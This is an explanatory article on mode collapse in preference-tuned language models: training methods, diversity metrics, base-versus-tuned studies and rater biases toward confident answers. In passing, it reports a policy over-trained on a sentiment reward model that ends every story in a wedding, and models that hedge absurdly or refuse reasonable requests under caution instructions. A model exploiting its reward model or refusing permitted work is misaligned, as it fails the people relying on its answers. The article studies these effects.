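# Mode collapse in preference-tuned language models: how rater preferences for confident, structured answers narrow output style

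## What is mode collapse, and how is a language model tuned on preferences?

In mode collapse, a language model keeps giving answers with the same few forms or contents when many others would be acceptable. It sets in during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The model may repeat the same joke or metaphor, and chatbots tend to write in the same confident, thorough, orderly and inoffensive style whatever the question. One explanation is the preferences of the people who judge answers during post-training. If they keep choosing the confident, well-structured answer over the other one, a model trained on their choices may end up writing little else.

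Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats, so one prompt can lead to many answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how widely the probability spreads when a model is asked for a random whole number between 1 and 30, a request with no right answer. In the base version of gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, the most likely number had a probability of 6%, compared with 3.3% for a perfectly even choice. The base version has been pretrained on text but not yet trained as an assistant. In the tuned version, the number 17 had a probability of practically 100%, so thirty requests would produce 17 thirty times, while the base model's answers would scatter over much of the range. The prompts differed in that the base model saw two worked examples first and Ansari began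 the tuned model's reply with the word "Answer". Without that opening, 17 still had a probability of 99.7%.

The same thing happens with prose. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show five requests for a coffee joke that all returned the same pun, about a coffee that filed a police report because it "got mugged". *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) found that 909 of 1,008 jokes from an early ChatGPT were identical to one of the same 25. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared one base model, Llama 3.1, with several assistants built on it. The base model's coffee poem opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and moves on to receptors and synapses. Two assistants tuned by different teams both wrote tidy couplets about aroma and morning. The printed poems include contest winners, so they illustrate the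 contrast but don't measure it.

### From pretraining to preferences

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, so the model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the largest Llama 3.1 base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, an assistant of the same size, answers in two sentences. Much of the variation that post-training removes is unwanted, which is why the definition of mode collapse needs its last clause, "when many others would be acceptable".

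Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to imitate them token by token. The model learns the question-and-answer format from these examples.

Then the developers collect preferences. A rater, a person paid or invited to judge, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The resulting preference pair records which answer won and usually nothing about why, so a choice made for accuracy and a choice made for tone look alike in the data. From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, usually itself a language model adapted to output a single score for each answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

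P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [ exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater shown both answers picks A. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer being scored, so a joke given in response to the same prompt gets the same score no matter how many times the model has already produced it.

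In the last step of the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. The language model under training now goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Pushed too hard towards a high score, a policy can drift into text that exploits errors in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Zhang and colleagues write the objective in its standard form:

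maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

Here π is the policy, x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer drawn from the policy, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E is the average over prompts and answers. π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and π(· | x) is the policy's distribution over all possible answers to x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The positive number β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

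The KL penalty discourages narrowing, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the policy puts all its probability on one answer that the reference model gives one time in thirty. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 30, about 3.4, and the penalty is 3.4β. If that answer's reward is more than 3.4β above the reference model's average, the fully collapsed policy has a higher reward after the penalty than a policy identical to the reference model.

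Lambert describes direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, as a simpler way to solve the same optimization problem. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate answers during training. Each step takes preference pairs and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. β again controls how far the policy can drift from that model.

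Current recipes keep this order and add a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, replaces the reward model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the training of the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model family. The training used about 2.3 million demonstrations produced by two other models, about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO, and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. For the version that answers without written-out reasoning, the developers added preference pairs judged by a GPT model. The "rater" in a current pipeline can therefore be a language model, called an AI judge, instead of a person, and a good share of the training may involve no rater.

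### Where the term comes from

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, meaning the most common value or one of several common ones. Researchers first used the term "mode collapse" about generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. One network produces images, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network can succeed by repeatedly producing a few convincing kinds of image and leaving out the rest of what it was meant to imitate.

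Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, extended the term to language models in the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022). The post compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an earlier base model that was probably not its exact parent. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that the question has no one answer, and often assigned a single token a probability above 99%, while davinci's replies varied. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight lean to 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily to 97.

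Janus also tried to dislodge the stock replies. When Janus rewrote a sentence by hand, the model would adapt to the change and then often return to its usual ending, sometimes word for word. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities before the model samples each token, did little at 1.4 and produced gibberish at 1.9. Training had therefore done more than sharpen the probabilities uniformly, since a user could have reversed that by raising the temperature.

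The post's title originally included the words "due to RLHF", but that diagnosis was wrong. Janus later added a correction saying that several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, citing OpenAI's index of its models, describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on highly scored model samples. The successor, davinci-003, was the RLHF model. A later reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports early experiments in which text-davinci-002 collapsed more than the RLHF model did, and some cases where RLHF models produced more varied outputs than base models.

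The correction shows that severe collapse can occur without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It does not rule out raters as a cause, because OpenAI selected the fine-tuning samples using scores that people had given them.

The post does include one second-hand case that certainly involved a reward model. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus about a policy that the company had accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The policy's text ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. At least once, it broke off its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

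### What the term covers

Writers now use "mode collapse" for at least three phenomena, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

In its narrowest use, "mode collapse" means repetition within a prompt, where a model gives the same answer when it is sent the same request again. The number 17 and the coffee pun are examples. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call this intra-model repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*.

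Sameness across prompts is more about style than content. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online essay, mentions the "ChatGPTese" of chatbot prose and the recognisable look of pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Lambert illustrates the sameness in prose with two answers to a question about sleeping better. One, in the style of an early model, is a single sentence of advice. The other, in the current style, has a title, a stated goal, two lists with headings and a rule to remember. A model could give different advice on every request and still use that layout each time. This kind of sameness is the closest to the complaint about register, and random numbers provide little evidence about it.

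Jiang and colleagues use the term inter-model homogeneity for similarity between different companies' models. When they asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But they dispute how Jiang and colleagues described and measured the effect, especially the use of unrelated prompts as the baseline for similarity.

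Ansari's results show that each model's output can narrow within a prompt without the models becoming alike. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the outputs were less evenly distributed after tuning, but the models did not settle on the same number: gemma-3-4b went to 17, Llama-3.1-8B to 14 and Qwen2.5-3B to 23. The time metaphors are similar across models, which may be due to something besides each company's own tuning, such as overlapping pretraining text.

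Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse, despite the similar name. It is the decay of models trained on text that earlier models generated. Karouzos and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that the rare parts of the distribution progressively disappear as this training is repeated recursively. Mode collapse, by contrast, can appear in a single round of post-training, even if the base model never saw machine-written text.

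### The proposed chain of causes

The explanation that starts from the raters has three links:

1. Raters prefer answers with certain features, such as a confident tone, length, visible structure and the absence of anything that might offend, even when the rival answer is equally good.
2. The reward model, fitted to those choices, gives higher scores to answers with these features.
3. The policy, trained to score well, concentrates its probability on answers that have them.

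Each link could fail on its own. Raters might choose answers mainly for correctness, with style as a by-product. A reward model could learn to reward a feature the raters never cared about, or miss one they did. Raters' preference for structure also does not by itself explain why the policy gives one structured answer when thousands of others would score about as well. Explaining that requires something in the training objective, or a further preference among the raters for familiar wording. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so there is no separate reward model to inspect for the second link.

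Another possible cause of the narrowing is the demonstrations, which the model is trained on before any preference pairs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) follows OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, through its published training stages. It measures how far the model's answers are from a distribution the model was asked to reproduce, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. On that task, the preference stage (DPO) increased the distance by about as much as training on demonstrations (SFT) had.

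## How much range is lost, and how is it measured?

The distance measured for OLMo-2 can be calculated only when someone can specify the correct distribution. Nobody can do that for a poem or for advice on sleep, so researchers measure how much a model's answers differ from one another, then compare that variety with the variety in answers from people, from other models, or from the same model before post-training. Only the last comparison measures how much range was lost in post-training, since a tuned model may be less varied than a crowd of people because its base model already was.

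The measured loss also depends on which answers the researchers compare. Most of the large studies sample the same prompt many times, so they measure variety among answers to one prompt (per-input diversity), not across answers to different prompts (across-input diversity).

### Five measures and an example

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. A set that never repeats a pair of consecutive words has a distinct-2 of 1. The ratio falls as the set grows, because common words recur, so it misleads when the samples differ in size. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) had 50 answers per prompt from each model and about three from people, so they compared answers two at a time, dividing the number of four-character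 sequences found in both by the number found in either.

Embedding measures compare answers by meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train the model to give related texts vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A lower average similarity across all pairs of answers indicates a more varied set.

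A contradiction measure uses a classifier to label pairs of texts by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One possible score is the number of contradicting pairs.

The Vendi score converts pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers. Put the similarities among n answers into an n-by-n table with ones on the diagonal, divide every entry by n, and compute the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and describe how far the answers spread in independent directions. Then:

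Vendi score = exp( − Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if no two have anything in common.

Exact match treats two answers as the same only if their strings are identical, which suits one-word answers. The formula above also gives an effective number here, with each answer's share of the total in place of the eigenvalues. Schaeffer and colleagues computed it for their time metaphors, after a language model had labelled what each answer compared time to. The 617 answers that used a single metaphor contained 11 different comparisons, but 85.1% of the answers compared time to a river, and the effective number was only 1.86.

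Suppose a model answers "Should I rent or buy a home?" four times:

- Renting is wiser.
- Don't purchase; lease.
- I'd avoid owning property.
- Stay a tenant for now.

A fifth answer then disagrees: "Buying is wiser." The embedding similarity in the table is an assumed value of 0.90 for every pair.

| Measure | Four answers for renting | With "Buying is wiser" added |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (different words / all words) | 15/15 = 1.00 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
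| Different answers by exact match | 4 | 5 |
| Average embedding similarity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vendi score from the embeddings | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Contradicting pairs | 0 of 6 | 4 of 10 |

The first four answers give the same advice, but by word count they are as varied as possible. The only answer that disagrees lowers distinct-1 because it repeats "is wiser" from an earlier answer. The embedding figures hardly change if the embedding model places "Buying is wiser" close to "Renting is wiser", which is plausible because the sentences share a subject and two of their three words. The contradiction count detects the disagreement, but it would be little use for jokes or poems, which rarely contradict each other. The Vendi score depends entirely on the similarities used to compute it. If these were based on shared words, the first four answers would score 4, the highest possible score for four answers.

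### Measuring register

All five answers in the example are short, blunt and certain, but nothing in the table reflects that. Embedding similarity, the most common measure in this literature, is a poor guide to register. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, similarity of form. The rank correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings was 0.417 for meaning and 0.140 for form, and the correlation for form was not statistically significant. Whether the answers used lists (0.590), their length (0.412) and their headings (0.389) all correlated more strongly with the form ratings.

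Schaeffer and colleagues report a similar result. Answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Any house style those models have barely affects this measure when the topics differ.

Formatting can still distort an embedding measure. When Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, piloted one on free-form answers, the model ernie-4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier in content, but this was due to its verbosity and formatting. When limited to one-word answers, it was in the more conventional half of the models.

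Distinct n-grams react to stock phrases but also to topic and length, and exact match on one-word answers excludes register by design. Measuring a narrowed register therefore requires counting features such as lists, headings, length, stock openings, hedges and grammatical constructions. Tuning has shifted the style if the averages of these counts change, and has narrowed it if the counts vary less from one text to the next. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measures this variation by scaling each of 67 linguistic features to its distribution in human texts and then summing the variances.

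### Repetition in open-ended answers

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested, reporting detailed results for 25 models. For each model and prompt, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts.

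A similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than that contrast suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs, 61.2% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

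Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to their prompts, so their figures can't show whether people would have been more varied. Davey and colleagues compared models with people on other prompts. They ran 23 open-weight models on 390 prompts in 13 languages, taken from a collection in which volunteers had written several answers to each prompt. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers by two different people. That comparison favours the people, since one model answering 50 times resembles one person answering repeatedly. Comparing different models with different people is fairer. The models' average similarity is then 0.750, which shrinks the gap by more than half. On this measure, people's answers were more varied than the models' in every language except Basque, where they were less varied.

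The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which might have inflated the overlap. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and repeated the same-model comparison on character sequences, and the gap only fell from 0.141 to 0.138. But they didn't test any model both before and after tuning, so the gap between models and people could predate post-training.

### One-word answers

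Parikh avoids the embedding dispute by asking models for one-word answers. The October 2026 version of the census sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When the request was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

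Oak still had a 95% share when Parikh dropped the one-word instruction and recorded the first tree each reply settled on, so the instruction does not create the effect. Word frequency alone does not explain it either. If the models drew from the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the top answer would have an average share of 12%, but the observed share was 63%.

A survey of US undergraduates from around 2004 provides a human comparison for 20 of the categories. On average, the top answer made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The tasks differed, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. For the 14 categories with full human data, Parikh also gave each model a single vote, to match one answer per person. The effective number of answers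 was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The clearest exception was "country", for which 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

Each model also has a surprisal score, which measures how unusual its answers are. The score is the average of −log₂ of each answer's share among all the other models' answers, slightly adjusted so that an answer no other model gave gets a finite value. One extra bit means that the answers are half as common among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30. Heavily post-trained assistants from the large companies tend to score low, and lightly tuned models tend to score high. This pattern is consistent with tuning narrowing the range of answers, but the census can't isolate the effect of tuning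 because size, age and amount of tuning vary together across the 105 models.

### The same model before and after tuning

West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with four versions tuned from it: one with SFT only, one with DPO added, the full Tülu 3 recipe, and Meta's own assistant. Each model produced 1,500 valid answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models picked 7 slightly more often than an even spread would predict, and the tuned versions picked it much more often. The chi-squared statistic, which here measures departure from an even spread, was roughly ten or more times as large for the tuned versions as for the base models. Among the tuned versions, it was smallest for the SFT-only version and largest for Meta's assistant.

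The result partly reversed when West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one answer. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats. The base models' sequences did too, but the tuned models' sequences most often had none. Measuring only how often each number occurs would therefore have made the tuned models look more random than the base model, even though their sequences were less random.

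A predictable player loses at rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had models play against an opponent that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the larger base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points. The gap was 21 points for the SFT-only version, 34 for the full Tülu recipe and 50 for Meta's assistant.

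Their poetry test comes closer to measuring register. People compared short poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from the base model and two of the assistants, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate contests. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics but never won for pleasantness. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The test is small, with five poems per model on each topic, and it doesn't measure variety, since a model could write the same original poem every time.

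Range can also mean differences of outlook within a simulated population. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked models to play 150 different people and name the colour each person associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. A real person's two answers tend to be closer to each other than to other people's answers. If a model picks colours at random, each simulated person's two answers differ as much from each other as from anyone else's, so the variety doesn't reflect different outlooks. The study therefore measures the gap between variation across people and variation within each person, averaged over people and divided by √2. Real people scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that.

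Preference-tuned models scored about half a point lower on this scale than their counterparts without preference tuning. They also did worse on a second task about which animals or politicians resemble each other, although a pair of Gemma models was an exception at some settings. The comparison covers only the later part of training, because in most of the five pairs both models had already learned to follow instructions. The only true base model was excluded because it gave too many invalid answers. Four of the five preference-tuned models had learned from AI judges, so the result is weak evidence about human raters.

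### Grammar, rhetoric and layout

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of style in base and tuned models. The researchers took 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared its continuation with the author's own on 66 features, such as hedges, passives and nouns made from verbs, which the linguist Douglas Biber had assembled to distinguish kinds of writing.

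The base versions of Llama 3 used most stylistic features at close to human rates, but the tuned versions did not. Tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate and nouns such as "consumption" or "destruction" at one and a half to two times. GPT-4o, which has no public base version, used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did and included it in 23% of its texts. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

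Most of these figures are averages, so they are better evidence of a shift in style than of a narrowing. The same habits also recur across genres, which does suggest narrowing. The models used a dense, noun-heavy style suited to reports even when continuing speech and informal writing. The word "palpable," though ordinary in a novel, is odd in a news article. Reinhart and colleagues could not determine which part of post-training was responsible because the developers had not published enough about it, but they suggest raters' preferences and the choice of training tasks as possible causes.

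*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises a similar comparison on English and Czech texts. Base models generally matched the style of each genre better than instruction-tuned ones, but every model deviated in its own way, and there was no single "AI language".

Qiu and colleagues put numbers on that last point, using 25 measures of meaning and form on at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 prompts. They express likeness between models as:

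N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_within is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same prompt. D_between is the distance between answers from two models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all models and prompts. N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. N was 0.905 for embeddings, 0.341 for overlap in wording, 0.242 for the use of headings, 0.115 for stock openings and 0.101 for stock closings.

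The models therefore produce similar content in different styles, and each is consistent in its own style. In their use of headings, two answers from the same model were 0.080 apart, while answers from two different models were 0.404 apart. Because these figures compare answers to the same input, they don't show whether a model that reliably uses headings for one question uses them for every question.

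Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families through one release a year from 2024 to 2026. Within-model distance changed significantly on 22 measures, falling on 17 of them. Distance between models rose on 14 of 21. It fell by 39.8% for the use of lists and rose by 169% for how models close an answer. Size and architecture also changed between releases, so the trend can't be attributed to tuning alone.

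### Models that vary more than people

Post-training sometimes leaves a model at least as varied as the people it is supposed to resemble. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. When the answers are separate options, this is the sum of the options' squared probabilities. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one, so the model is too narrow if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

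If 80% of people answer yes to a survey question and 20% answer no, the human collision probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that says yes half the time has a collision probability of 0.50, so R is 0.50 / 0.68 = 0.74. The model's answers are more varied than the population's, but in the wrong proportions. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's error can raise or lower R. Random variation between training runs and the size of the model's bias both raise it, but a bias away from the answers people favour lowers it, and this effect can outweigh the other two.

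The study tested four small instruction-tuned models from Google and Alibaba. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were less varied than people's. On programming problems, the study compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions, measuring degrees of similarity instead of counting exact matches. There R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one tuned model wrote more varied programs than people did. Whether the output was more or less varied than people's depended on the model and the task.

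High variety can also be a sign of failure. Davey and colleagues read the output of the smallest Gemma 3 models, which had looked diverse in Japanese and Basque, and found incoherent strings of characters. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting diversity only among acceptable answers.

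## How are ratings made, and do raters prefer confident answers?

The proposed chain of causes starts with the rater's choice. If raters choose confident answers more often than those answers deserve, they may like the tone, or they may have no quick way to check whether the answers are true. The second possibility depends on who the raters are, how much time they have, and what they are instructed to reward.

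### The raters and their instructions

To train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test that compared their rankings with the researchers' own and checked whether they could recognise sensitive content. Those who passed ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

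Anthropic left more to its raters' intuition, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Most of its data came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic selected people who wrote well, expecting them to be good judges too, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Its researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

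Instructions can push raters towards caution as well as confidence. OpenAI told its contractors to reward honest admissions of uncertainty, and the resulting model sometimes hedged absurdly. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it, listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the contractors had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. Janus got a similar stock reply from text-davinci-002, that the question has no one answer. But OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when judging training data, which pushed them towards confidence. It reversed that order for the final evaluations.

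*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that current pipelines differ strikingly in how they select and instruct raters and combine their judgements, and that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), 40 professional annotators received their instructions through an intermediary and could not question the researchers directly, as raters could in OpenAI's shared chat room. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), researchers hired graduates through Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. They tested the graduates on ten examples, paid them $15 an hour, and let them skip comparisons they had no idea how to judge. Participants in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had to justify their evaluations in writing and were told to pay close attention to both content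 and formatting.

Those last three are research studies, and the companies that train the large assistants may do things differently. The raters' task has also changed since 2022. Lambert describes preference tuning today as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences. If RLVR now automatically checks whether answers in mathematics and code are correct, style makes up more of what raters still judge.

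### Time, pay and fact-checking

Reported times for a single judgement range from seconds to several minutes. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), three postgraduates earned $0.05 per sample, and the researchers expected each sample to take about 20 seconds. Raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026) took a median of just under two minutes to compare outputs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

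For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters read pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and scored them on six qualities. The slowest rater took a median of 418 seconds per pair, and the fastest took 108. To read 1,000 words in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read more than 550 words a minute, about twice the usual speed, and would have no time left for scoring. The fastest rater was probably skimming, although every rater kept a steady pace across all 60 pairs.

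Checking a fact takes longer than judging tone. A rater notices tone, fluency and layout while reading, but has to look up each factual claim separately, and a long answer can contain dozens. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid Prolific workers £0.30 to score the overall quality of two answers, and £0.60 to check two answers for errors, with instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, so even the people checking for errors typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. At the lower rate, a rater who spent two extra minutes per pair verifying claims would have earned about £5 an hour.

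Anthropic did not expect its workers to do much fact-checking. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking. Raters may also notice a dubious claim and still prefer the answer that contains it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated which words raters looked at while choosing. In an example about flavouring beef patties, one rater focused on a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, but still chose that answer as more helpful.

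Raters who are short of time may therefore judge answers by their tone. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation research, tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement between annotators for the wrong reasons. But the link to tone is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have varied raters' time or pay and measured which answers they then preferred.

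The closest test is *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on performance-based pay for people correcting AI-suggested annotations. It measured their accuracy, not their preferences. People who spent longer were more accurate, though they also changed more annotations that were already correct. They set their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused these differences.

Quick judgements can be accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the outputs, so they knew which were better. Raters who compared outputs identified those differences more accurately than raters who scored them against experts' checklists, even though scoring took more than twice as long.

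### Missed errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions.

In a first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less.

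The crowdworkers also had trouble judging faults separately. When the researchers mixed in answers to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Their accuracy ratings therefore partly reflected a general impression of the answer. Checking for errors did change that impression, since overall scores tracked errors more closely among people who had just checked for them than among people who had not.

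For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the prompts. One told the model to answer authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well, and another to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Two more varied the complexity of the language. Five models wrote 1,500 answers, and crowdworkers saw the prompts and answers but not the instructions. One group scored quality, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive each answer was. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

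The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group marked an error. "Inconsistency" means the answer misrepresents something in the prompt.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
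| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

When the three kinds of answer were ranked by factual errors, the crowdworkers' order was the reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers found errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did in assertive answers, but less than twice as often in cautious ones. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but a modest bias would not account for an elevenfold difference.

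Complex language did not have the same effect. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones.

Raters also gave assertive answers higher scores. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This is weaker evidence than the error rates, because good answers may sound more assertive. The rating form makes this more likely, because it labelled the criterion "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and an answer can hardly be persuasive without seeming good.

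The cautious instruction also changed the content of the models' answers as well as their style. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is both unassertive and unhelpful. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error rates and found much the same pattern when they included them, but they do not mention excluding them from the correlation. Some cautious answers that were not refusals were also poor. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin.

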